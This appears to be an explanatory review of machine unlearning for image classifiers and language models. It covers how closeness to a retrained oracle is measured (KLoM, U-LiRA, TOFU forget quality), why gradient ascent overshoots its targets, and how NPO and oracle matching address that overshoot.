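# Predicting the Retrained Model as a Target for Machine Unlearning

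## The retrained model as the goal of unlearning and how closeness to it is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though certain examples had never been in its training data. Interest began with privacy law, particularly the European Union's right to be forgotten, and has since spread to copyrighted text, outdated records and data poisoned by attackers. Deleting a file from a training set does not change a model already trained on it, because training has spread the file's effect across the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. One recent family of methods predicts what a model retrained without the file would output, then adjusts the existing model until its outputs match the prediction.

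To train a model, a developer starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. An image classifier outputs logits, one raw score per class, which the softmax formula turns into probabilities that add up to one. A language model likewise outputs one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the softmax turns these into probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights, usually on a small dataset and with a small fraction of the original computation.

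An unlearning request divides the training set into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. Success is measured against the oracle, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training an oracle satisfies the request perfectly but takes about as much compute as training the original model, which is impractical when models are large or requests are frequent. An unlearning algorithm is therefore meant to bring the existing model close to the oracle with much less compute.

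A retrained model usually guesses when asked about forgotten material. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author absent from its training data. Its most likely answers were a professional videographer, a respected dermatologist in Taipei and a massage therapist. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that training a model to refuse such questions, or to spread its probability evenly over all answers, is correct only where the retrained model would do the same. They also prove a bound on the difference between the two models. For example, if the retrained model would put 30% of its probability on some group of answers, because the retain set supports them too, and an unlearning method pushes that group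 down to 1%, then the two models' probabilities for at least one set of answers differ by 29 percentage points or more.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Two definitions make "close to the oracle" precise, and Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, the paper that introduced datamodel matching, start from both. Write S for the training set, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. Let A be the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. Training involves chance, so A(S) stands for a random draw from all the models that training on S could produce. Exact unlearning requires, for every forget set F, that

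U(A(S), F) has the same distribution as A(R).

In words, if someone trained and unlearned many times over, the resulting collection of models would be statistically identical to a collection of oracles. Deep networks rarely allow anything so strict at a tolerable cost. Approximate, or (ε, δ), unlearning allows some slack. For every forget set F and every set O of possible models, it requires both

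Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] + δ.

The set O can represent any property we want to test, such as "labels this photograph a dog". Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001, and 20% of oracles have the property. Then at most 22.2% of unlearned models can have it under the first inequality, and at least 18.0% must have it under the second. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. The inequalities take their form from differential privacy, which limits what a published result reveals about any one person. They provide a similar guarantee that someone who inspects the unlearned model can infer little more about the forget set than they could from an oracle.

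Algorithms that provably meet this definition exist for convex models, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. For large neural networks, according to Georgiev and colleagues, methods with proofs tend to lose substantial accuracy or require a different training procedure from the start. Most work on neural networks therefore uses methods without proofs, and researchers have to test how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained one.

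### Why the comparison uses outputs, and many models

Although the definition is about models, and therefore their weights, evaluators compare outputs for two reasons. Weights occupy a space of millions or billions of dimensions, where a few hundred sample models are far too few to characterise a distribution. Weights are also a poor guide to behaviour, because swapping two hidden units of a network along with their connections rearranges the weights but leaves the outputs unchanged. If two collections of models are indistinguishable, then so is anything computed from them, including their outputs. A large difference in outputs therefore refutes a claim of (ε, δ)-unlearning, but agreement on the tested inputs does not prove it.

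Comparing against a single oracle is not enough either. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. Cho and colleagues trained three language models on the same retain set with different random seeds. For the answer "a professional videographer", the three gave negative log-likelihoods of 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4 nats (natural-log units), which correspond to probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. An unlearned model that gave the answer a probability of 2% would be far from the first oracle but well inside the range of the three. One can instead test whether running an unlearning algorithm many times yields the same spread as retraining many times. Georgiev and colleagues cite an argument by Anvith Thudi and colleagues that evaluating approximate unlearning makes sense only at the level of the algorithm, never for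 an individual model.

### KLoM

The measure that Georgiev and colleagues built on this reasoning is KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. The margin condenses a classifier's logits on one input into a single number:

margin = z − ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …),

where z is the logit of the correct class and z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits of the other classes. It equals ln(p / (1 − p)), with p the probability that the model gives the correct class, so a model at 50% has a margin of 0 and a model at 90% has a margin of about 2.2. Unlike p itself, the margin does not bunch up near 1 when a model is very confident.

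KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For two histograms with shares p₁, p₂, … and q₁, q₂, …, it is the sum over bins of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), in nats. It is zero when the histograms agree. It is not symmetric, and KLoM uses the oracles' histogram as p, so the bins where oracles are common count most.

To compute KLoM, an evaluator trains 100 oracles on the retain set and, separately, 100 models on the full training set, then runs the unlearning algorithm on each of the latter. This gives 100 oracle margins and 100 unlearned margins for each input. The evaluator clips all the margins to the range from −100 to 100, since some methods produce enormous values, sorts each group into 20 bins and takes the KL divergence between the two histograms. If a bin is empty in only one histogram, the evaluator sets its share there to 0.00001 to avoid a zero inside the logarithm. This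 also caps the score. If all the oracles fall in one bin and no unlearned models fall in that bin, the score is ln(1 / 0.00001), or 11.5. The paper gives the cap as roughly 12.

An invented example with five bins shows how the score behaves. The columns give the number of models out of 100, all evaluated on the same image from the forget set.

| Margin | Oracles | Method A | Method B | Method C |
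|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| −2 to 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 40 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 10 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| KLoM | | 0.03 | 5.2 | 10.3 |

For method A the sum is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15), which is 0 + 0.115 − 0.047 − 0.041, or about 0.03. Method B has forgotten too little, so its models are still too confident about the image. Nearly all of its score comes from two bins that together hold half the oracles and none of method B's models. These bins add 0.9 and 4.2. Method C has forgotten too much. Its score would be 10.3 whether its margins were −3 or −90, because KLoM no longer depends on the distance between the histograms once they stop overlapping.

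Georgiev and colleagues compute the score for points in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set of images outside the training data. They report the 95th percentile within each set and the average of those three figures. Tuning on the forget-set score alone can select a model far less accurate than the oracle. They tuned each method this way in one comparison using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On one of nine forget sets, the settings chosen for gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the forget set) gave a model with 10.9% accuracy, about what random guessing achieves, against 88.5% for the oracle.

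### U-LiRA and the constant model

Before KLoM, the most demanding test in use was U-LiRA, which Jamie Hayes and colleagues adapted from membership inference, an attack that uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. The evaluator trains many models and has them unlearn random forget sets, then, for each example, fits two bell curves, one to the margins of models that trained on the example and unlearned it, the other to the margins of models that never trained on it. An adversary then looks at a new unlearned model's margin on an example and picks the curve under which that margin is more likely. The model has unlearned half the test examples and never trained on the other half, so if unlearning worked perfectly, the adversary would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

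Georgiev and colleagues found that a useless model can get a perfect U-LiRA score. Suppose an unlearning method damages the model so badly that its margin is 7 on every input. On the unlearned examples, 7 is the peak of the "unlearned" curve, so the adversary answers "unlearned" and is right every time. On the examples the model never trained on, the margin is still 7, so the adversary gives the same answer and is wrong every time. Its average accuracy is 50%, which counts as a perfect score for the unlearning method. In practice, gradient ascent with too high a learning rate came close to a perfect score, but validation accuracy fell by 20%.

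The constant model fails under KLoM. All 100 of its copies land in a single bin, while oracle margins vary between runs and between images, so on most images few or no oracles share that bin. In the example above, a constant 7 lies outside every bin that holds an oracle and scores 10.3. KLoM detects this failure because it compares the model with an outside reference of known quality, whereas U-LiRA compares the model's behaviour on unlearned points with its behaviour on unseen points, which a broken model can make identical. KLoM also needs only around 100 unlearning runs, where U-LiRA generally takes about 2,000, and it keeps the forget set fixed, so it detects effects that appear only when particular examples are removed together. However, U-LiRA needs no choice of bins, and it scores individual models before averaging, which is closer to the situation of someone who has to release one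 model.

Scoring a method with KLoM on ten forget sets requires a thousand oracles, each a full retraining, which is feasible for a small image network but not for a large language model. Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, eliminated most of this retraining for image classifiers by publishing the models. Their benchmark has over 100 networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 and over 100 oracles for each of ten forget sets. It has the same for three forget sets from Living-17, a set of animal photographs drawn from ImageNet. The margins are precomputed, so a researcher with a new method runs only the unlearning. The team also recomputed KLoM with 2 to 100 models per group and judged 100 enough for a reliable score.

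This form of KLoM applies to classifiers, because a margin requires one correct class. Rinberg and colleagues outline an extension to text that treats the true next token at each position in a fixed passage as the correct class, computes KLoM at each position, and averages the results. Their paper only proposes this extension, which would still require ensembles of retrained language models.

### TOFU's forget quality

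Language-model researchers mostly use a substitute that takes less compute. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) rules out the evaluation proposed for a 2023 unlearning competition, which called for more than 500 copies of a model, because it would take too much compute for language models. Its benchmark uses a single retrained model instead. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, so no existing model could have seen the facts before. The original model is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs. The retrained model, or oracle, is the same pretrained model fine-tuned without the forget set, so only the fine-tuning stage starts over. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, or 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

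For each forget-set question, the evaluator computes a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average likelihood of several wrong answers) / (likelihood of a paraphrase of the right answer).

Each likelihood is the model's probability for the whole answer raised to the power 1/length, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. For example, one question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer replaces it with "Romance" but keeps the rest of the wording. A model that trained on the fact should have a ratio well below 1. The evaluator compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the oracle using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that fall below it, and the test statistic is the largest difference between those shares. Forget quality is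 the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from one distribution. A model with a forget quality above 0.05 counts as indistinguishable from the oracle. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on the 1% forget set, and on larger sets the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

Forget quality and KLoM both compare distributions, but KLoM compares them over many models for a single input, while forget quality compares them over many questions for a single pair of models. Forget quality therefore doesn't account for variation between training runs, which was the reason for using distributions in the first place. It also doesn't compare the models question by question, so an unlearned model could have the wrong ratio on every question and still match the oracle's overall histogram.

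The p-value also depends on the number of questions. Suppose the largest gap between the two curves is 0.2. By the usual large-sample approximation, the p-value is about 0.40 with the 40 questions of the 1% forget set, which clearly passes the 0.05 threshold, and about 0.0007 with the 200 questions of the 5% set, which clearly fails. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) distinguishes whether a mismatch is detectable from how large it is. With 200 questions, the p-value cannot fall below 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹, the value it takes when the two sets of ratios do not overlap. The same paper reports a model that passed with a p-value of 0.58 although its text had degenerated towards gibberish.

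A more serious weakness is that forget quality depends on one chosen paraphrase. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn the 1% forget set from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is best. It rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 after, even though the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05.

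Their alternative, FADE, is conceptually closer to KLoM. The evaluator samples 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and from the oracle, measures the likelihood each model assigns to the other's answers, and adds the KL divergences in both directions. The baseline is the score between two oracles trained with different seeds, which is the lowest that chance variation in training allows. None of the five unlearning methods they tested came close to this baseline on TOFU, and gradient ascent moved further from the oracle as training went on. The videographer answer measured between 1.2 and 6.4 nats under the three oracles, but 1,856 nats after gradient ascent on the 10% forget set.

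*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), from the group that maintains TOFU, moves away from relying on forget quality. It classes forget quality as a privacy metric and notes that such metrics often assume an oracle or a perfectly matched holdout set, which limits their use outside research. The group tested twelve other measures on models known to have trained, or not trained, on the forgotten facts. A variant of the truth ratio separated the two groups of models best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.43 out of 1 under relearning, in which the evaluator fine-tunes an unlearned model on the forgotten material to see how fast the knowledge returns. The truth ratio, from which forget quality is computed, is therefore useful for telling whether a model has trained on a fact, but much less useful for telling whether an apparent loss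 of knowledge will last.

Forget quality is still widely used. *TULIP* (2026) and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) define it as it was originally defined, by comparison with a model trained only on the retain set. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes TOFU as one of the most widely used benchmarks for language models and scores results on it with composite measures of erasing and retention. A high forget quality in a recent paper is best read as weak evidence of closeness to the oracle, and even weaker evidence when the forget set is small.

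### Removing data and removing a capability

So far, unlearning has meant removing the influence of particular training examples, but people also use the word for making a model lose a concept or an ability, whichever examples it came from. Dorna and colleagues call this open-ended unlearning. Their examples include WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and a task of removing all knowledge of Harry Potter. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes between methods meant to remove knowledge from inside a model and methods that only keep it out of the outputs, accepting that it may still be there. Its formal definition of the goal is still the one used here, an output distribution as close as possible to that of the retrained model.

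The retrained model is the wrong standard for removing a capability. On WMDP, success means accuracy near 25%, the rate of random guessing, with general knowledge intact. A model retrained from scratch without a few hundred virology papers may still answer most of the questions as well as before if textbooks and review articles in the retain set cover the same material. In that case, an unlearning algorithm that reproduced the retrained model exactly would completely remove the influence of those papers but not the hazardous capability.

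## Why raising the loss on forgotten data overshoots

An unlearning algorithm has to move an existing model towards the oracle without knowing what the oracle would output. For the simplest models, further training on the retain set is enough, because the loss on that set has a single minimum, which is the oracle. A deep network's loss has no unique minimum, and Georgiev and colleagues point out that once training has brought the loss down, more training on the retain set hardly changes the network's predictions on the forget set. Most methods therefore also raise the loss on the forget set. The rationale is that training lowered this loss, so raising it should undo the training.

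### What gradient ascent does to one example

The loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Ordinary training computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and steps the opposite way. Gradient ascent steps along the gradient instead. The effect is easiest to see by applying a step of size η directly to the logits. One step of ascent

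- lowers the correct answer's logit by η · (1 − p), and
- raises every other answer's logit by η times that answer's current probability.

Ordinary training makes the same changes with the signs reversed, so it slows down as p approaches 1. Ascent takes larger steps as p falls. The correct logit drops by 0.01η per step when p is 99%, by 0.5η at 50%, and by 0.99η at 1%. After that, the step stays close to η however long the procedure runs. The loss at these three probabilities is 0.01, 0.69 and 4.6 nats, and it keeps rising because −ln p has no upper limit. If the model starts at 99% and the oracle would give this answer a probability of 50%, the model's steps are fifty times larger when it passes that point than at the start, and the formula has no term that would stop it there.

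The rule also doesn't specify what the model should output instead. Alternatives that already have high probability gain the most, which may be one reason badly damaged language models tend to repeat a single word.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the eventual result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On the 1% forget set, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply, and adding a loss on the retain set did not prevent this. Stopping at the sixth step would have helped, but the best step varied from case to case, and they found no pattern. Computing forget quality also requires the retrained model, so a developer could use it to choose the best step only after retraining.

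### The missing targets problem

The underlying difficulty is that a model unlearns different examples at different rates, so no single setting suits them all. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), which introduced U-LiRA, identified this difficulty. Georgiev and colleagues credit that paper with the observation and named it the missing targets problem. They describe two ways in which raising the loss on the forget set and holding it down on the retain set can miss the oracle.

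The oracle's loss on a forget example may be no higher than the original model's. In a blog post on their method, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine removing the Harry Potter books from a language model's training data. The books include the sentence "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more." Nothing in it is specific to wizards, and very similar text might appear in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* or a legal case. A model trained without the books could still predict the sentence well, so lowering its probability moves the model away from the oracle from the first step. Conversely, the oracle's loss should go up on a retained example that resembles forgotten ones, because the oracle has less evidence about it, yet the usual methods are designed to keep that loss low.

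Where the oracle's loss on a forgotten example is higher, it is higher by a finite amount. That amount is the example's target, and it depends on how much a model can learn about the example from the retain set. An image with many near-duplicates in the retain set might need almost no change, while an unusual one might need a lot.

The further the loss on forgotten data is raised past the target, the more harm it does. In the previous section's example, the retrained model puts 30% of its probability on a group of answers. A bound proved by Cong and colleagues shows that if the unlearned model puts only 1% on that group, its KL divergence from the retrained model is at least 0.78 nats. Each further tenfold cut in the group's probability raises this minimum by about 0.7 nats, without limit.

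### One stopping time for many examples

SCRUB, introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023), is similar to gradient ascent but more careful. It trains a copy of the original model, switching between two objectives after each epoch (a full pass through the data). The first is to increase the KL divergence between the original's output probabilities and the copy's on each example in the forget set. The second is to reduce that divergence on the retain set, along with the ordinary loss there. The objectives alternate because training on both at once made the loss oscillate. Training ends with extra epochs on the retain set to repair any damage. The retain-set epochs limit the side effects, but the divergence on the forget set, like the loss in gradient ascent, has no upper bound.

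Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on the forget set for uses such as removing a bias, but for privacy they want an error only as high as the oracle's, because an unusually bad prediction can reveal that someone asked for the example's removal. To avoid overshooting, they save the model after every epoch. They then measure the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, for instance from the same class, and go back to the saved model whose forget-set error is closest to that value. They report that this procedure, called rewinding, greatly improved resistance to membership inference.

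Rewinding supplies a target without retraining, but that target is a single average for the whole forget set. Suppose the oracle would give two forgotten images 95% and 15% confidence. A saved model that gives both 55% has the right average but is wrong by 40 points on each. *FaLW* (2026) uses a distribution of plausible confidences for each class, and unlearns an example less strongly when its confidence has dropped well below that distribution. Each example's own target is still unknown, and targets within a class can differ as much as they do for these two images.

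Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual examples while SCRUB unlearned a forget set from CIFAR-10. For each randomly selected image, they fitted a bell curve to the oracles' outputs and calculated the likelihood of the unlearned models' average output under that curve. For many forget examples, this likelihood rose as the models approached the oracles, then fell as SCRUB moved them past. The peaks came at different times, so any single stopping point would leave some images not yet forgotten and others overshot.

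Hayes and colleagues saw the same reversal in a language model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary instruction examples plus 300 of their own: random strings, invented private facts (such as a person's salary), and false answers (such as that the moon is made of cheese). They then tried to unlearn one group at a time and ran U-LiRA after each epoch. When they unlearned by training only on the retained examples, the random strings were hardest to detect after two epochs, but by the tenth they were as easy to detect as before unlearning. Their losses had become so large that they made the strings detectable. Overshooting can therefore occur without gradient ascent, if training moves the model far enough. The private facts and false answers became harder to detect only slowly, and U-LiRA's accuracy on them never fell below 80%.

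To avoid overshooting, Hayes and colleagues tried giving each random string its own stopping point. They calculated each string's average log-probability under models that had never trained on the strings. They then ran gradient ascent, leaving a string out of the update whenever its log-probability was no longer above that average, and ended the run once more than half the strings had dropped out. Many of the dropped strings kept losing probability. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to give any random string a large loss, so updates for the remaining strings also affected those that had already reached their targets. U-LiRA still identified over 75% of the strings correctly, where 50% would indicate perfect unlearning.

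Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* that, on TOFU, the loss rose steadily on forget examples outside the batch they were updating. An example can therefore pass its target even after the objective stops raising its loss directly. The objective also has to move the example back toward its target when it overshoots, as in oracle matching, which Georgiev and colleagues found rarely overshoots.

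### The same failure in text

Overshooting makes an image classifier confidently choose a wrong label, and it can make a language model's output incoherent. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a reward based on data attribution instead of raising the loss, gives an example from TOFU. The question asks which book by Edward Patrick Sullivan, an invented author, most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The paper scores three models' responses by their log-likelihood under the original model.

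| Model | Response | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Original | names the true title, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle* | −0.0074 |
| Retrained | names a made-up title, *The X-Ray of Shadows* | −0.9984 |
| Collapsed | repeats the word "keen" | −1.5005 |

Successful unlearning should produce a fluent but wrong answer here, as the retrained model does. But if the only aim is to minimize the likelihood of the forgotten data, the collapsed model scores best.

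The table is an indirect test of gradient ascent, which lowers the probability that the model being trained assigns to the true answer and never scores the model's own responses. The ranking should still apply, because the true answer and the retrained model's answer both begin by restating the question, so the retrained model must assign quite high probability to much of the true answer's wording. A model that can only produce "keen" assigns that wording almost no probability, which counts as success under gradient ascent's objective. Like the Harry Potter sentence, the opening words are ordinary language that a model also learns from the retain set.

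Lu and colleagues also plotted the retrained model's log-likelihood for the true answer to each forget question. The values varied widely, so no single threshold could be the target for every question. Liu and colleagues compared losses over time and found that gradient ascent combined with a retain loss could push the forget loss past the retrained model's and keep raising it.

### Bounded losses and NPO

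The best reply to all this is to change the loss so that it cannot run away. Zhang and colleagues do so with negative preference optimization (NPO). It adapts a method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected ones, here the answers in the forget set. For an answer with probability p now and p₀ under the original model, the loss is

(2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

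where β is a positive setting that the developer chooses. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

The weight starts at 1 and approaches 0 as p falls far below p₀. The table below shows the resulting push on the correct logit, in units of η, for an answer whose probability started at 90%, with β = 1.

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO weight | NPO |
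|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that this fading slows the drift of the weights in a simple logistic model whose forget examples have little in common. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the distance by about 100 under gradient ascent and roughly doubles it under NPO. On TOFU, NPO's forget quality levelled off instead of dropping sharply. NPO combined with a retain loss was the only method they tested that passed the 0.05 threshold on the 10% forget set while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

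NPO's weight depends only on p, p₀ and β, not on the oracle. Suppose two answers both start at 90%, but one has a target of 50% and the other a target of 1%. NPO gives them the same weight whenever their probabilities are equal, so it is still pushing the first answer down hard at 50% and has nearly stopped pushing the second before it reaches 1%. Changing β doesn't help, because one value applies to every example. At β = 0.1, the weight at 1% would still be 0.78, which would bring the second answer down faster but also carry the first further past its target. The loss has a lower bound, but reaches it only at p = 0. Zhang and colleagues regard some divergence as "perhaps unavoidable", since they see unlearning as reversing optimization.

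Lu and colleagues measured how much of the true answers' wording each model reproduced on the forget set, using ROUGE-L recall, which runs from 0 to 1. The aim is to match the retrained model's score, not to reach zero, and they found misses both above and below that score.

| Model | Llama 2, TOFU | Qwen3, TOFU | Llama 2, paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Retrained | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
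| Training on retain set only | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| SCRUB | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

NPO and SCRUB overshot on TOFU with Llama 2 and undershot with Qwen3, a model of similar size. Gradient ascent came close to the right score on the abstracts, but its score on the retain set there fell to 0.28, against 0.91 for the retrained model. On TOFU with Llama 2, all of gradient ascent's responses to forget questions were gibberish, as were 45% of SCRUB's and 24% of NPO's, but none of the retrained model's. Lu and colleagues ran NPO without a retain loss, so the version that Zhang and colleagues recommend would probably produce less gibberish. A retain loss protects fluency by preserving the wording that forgotten and retained answers share, but it doesn't show what probability the retrained model would assign to any particular forgotten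 answer.

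## Oracle matching: fine-tuning toward the retrained model's outputs

Oracle matching fine-tunes the original model until its outputs agree with those of the oracle, the retrained model. It assumes that a developer can look up the oracle's output on any training image but cannot copy its weights. Georgiev and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, since anyone with an oracle has already done the retraining that unlearning should avoid. It tests whether fine-tuning can reproduce the oracle when the targets are perfect, separately from the problem of predicting those targets. If fine-tuning could not do this, there would be little point in predicting them.

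Oracle matching could have failed, because the model might have copied the oracle's outputs on the images used for fine-tuning and still differed from it on all the others.

### The algorithm

The inputs are the original model, the oracle's logits and a sample size r. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Draw r images at random from the retain set.
2. Add the whole forget set.
3. For each small batch of these images, compute the loss: the squared difference between the model's logit and the oracle's logit, summed over the classes.
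4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next epoch starts with a new sample from the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues used batches of 512 images and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent worked about as well.

The loss uses no labels and treats forgotten and retained images the same way. Suppose the original model correctly classifies a retained photograph of a terrier with 97% confidence, while the oracle's confidence is 88% because many similar terriers were in the forget set. Training on the label would keep the confidence near 97%, but oracle matching lowers it to 88%. Oracle matching therefore requires no assumption about which losses should rise. Such an assumption was one of the two reasons that gradient ascent with a retain loss could miss the oracle.

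Each image also has a target for every class, so each CIFAR-10 image has ten targets. Unlike gradient ascent, oracle matching therefore specifies which wrong classes' outputs should increase, and by how much.

### Why the update stops at the target

For a single logit f with target t, the loss is (f − t)². Its gradient with respect to the weights is

2(f − t) · ∇f,

where ∇f is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises f fastest. Fine-tuning steps against the gradient. When the logit is above its target, f − t is positive and the step lowers the logit. At the target, f − t is zero, so the step is zero however large ∇f may be. Below the target, f − t is negative and the same formula raises the logit again.

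The same expression implies that a small step with learning rate η changes the logit f by about −2η‖∇f‖²(f − t), where t is the target and ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the logit and its target by about 1 − c, where c = 2η‖∇f‖².

The table below applies this rule to two invented forget images. The correct class's logit starts at 10 for both. One image has near-duplicates in the retain set, so its target is 9. The other is unusual and has a target of 2.

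| Step | Target 9, c = 0.5 | Target 2, c = 0.5 | Target 2, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.50 | 6.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 9.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 9.13 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 9.06 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 9.03 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

With c = 0.5, both images end up close to their targets, although one logit had to fall eight times as far as the other, and more steps would only bring them closer. In the last column, the learning rate is three times as high. The logit jumps past 2 on the first step, but f − t then changes sign, so the next step moves the logit back, and the swings get smaller. Even with a target, training would diverge if c were above 2, because each swing would be larger than the one before.

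NPO's steps fade too, but only in oracle matching does the fading depend on the oracle's output.

Squared error isn't the only loss with this property. With the KL divergence between the oracle's probabilities q and the model's probabilities p, the gradient for each class's logit is p − q, which also vanishes at the target and changes sign beyond it. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, use this kind of loss for language models, with an estimate in place of the oracle's true outputs. They point out that extra training then brings the model closer to the estimate instead of past it. By contrast, five of the six likelihood-lowering methods they tested reached or passed the oracle's level of forgetting at some learning rate in their range.

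In a real network all images share the same weights, so a step taken for one image also changes the outputs for others. Hayes and colleagues ran into this problem with the random strings they had dropped from their updates. Oracle matching keeps every forget image in the updates. If updates for other images push one past its target, its f − t is no longer zero, and the next update that includes it moves it back. The oracle's weights meet all the targets at once, so the targets are compatible and the loss can in principle reach zero, though nothing guarantees that fine-tuning a deep network will get there.

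### Models and forget sets

Georgiev and colleagues tested the idea on two image classifiers. They trained a small network, ResNet-9, for 24 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and used nine forget sets. They trained the larger ResNet-18 for 25 epochs on Living-17, a set of animal photographs from ImageNet.

| Set | Images | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | random |
| 2 | 100 | random |
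| 3 | 500 | random |
| 4 | 10 | highest on the first component |
| 5 | 100 | highest on the first component |
| 6 | 500 | 250 highest and 250 lowest on the first component |
| 7 | 10 | highest on the second component |
| 8 | 100 | highest on the second component |
| 9 | 500 | 250 highest and 250 lowest on the second component |

(The paper's list gives 500 images for set 3, but its text says 1,000.)

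The components come from a 50,000-by-50,000 table that estimates how much each training image affects the model's prediction on every other training image. Principal component analysis finds the strongest patterns in this table. Images that score high on the same pattern have similar effects and tend to look alike; for example, they might all be dogs facing the same way.

Coherent groups are a harder test than random ones because removing a group also removes images that resemble each of its members. Most images that resemble a randomly removed one stay in the retain set, so the oracle may still classify it easily. Georgiev and colleagues consider coherent sets more realistic than random ones, and harder to unlearn than the whole classes that earlier studies removed. On Living-17, they used one random set of 500 images and two coherent sets of 200. Each coherent set came from a single ImageNet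 class within one of Living-17's broader classes.

### The comparison with other methods

The baselines were gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set, SCRUB, the unchanged original model, and partial retraining. Partial retraining starts from random weights and trains on the retain set for fewer epochs than a full run.

Comparisons like this depend heavily on tuning. In the published version, Georgiev and colleagues searched 20 settings each for gradient ascent and for training on the retain set (four learning rates by five training lengths), and up to 360 settings for SCRUB, including twelve learning rates. They repeated these searches for each forget set and reported the best KLoM scores. For oracle matching, they ran one initial search, then changed only the number of epochs and the size of the retain sample between forget sets.

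This procedure favours the baselines, because a developer without oracles could not pick settings by KLoM. However, each learning rate tried for gradient ascent was ten times the last, so a better one could lie between two of them. Later work makes it less likely that poor tuning explains the result. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) applied gradient ascent, alone and combined with training on the retain set, to the same kind of network on CIFAR-10. It chose forget sets in the same way and also scored the results with KLoM. It reports that the results were extremely sensitive to the settings and that there was no clear criterion for when to stop.

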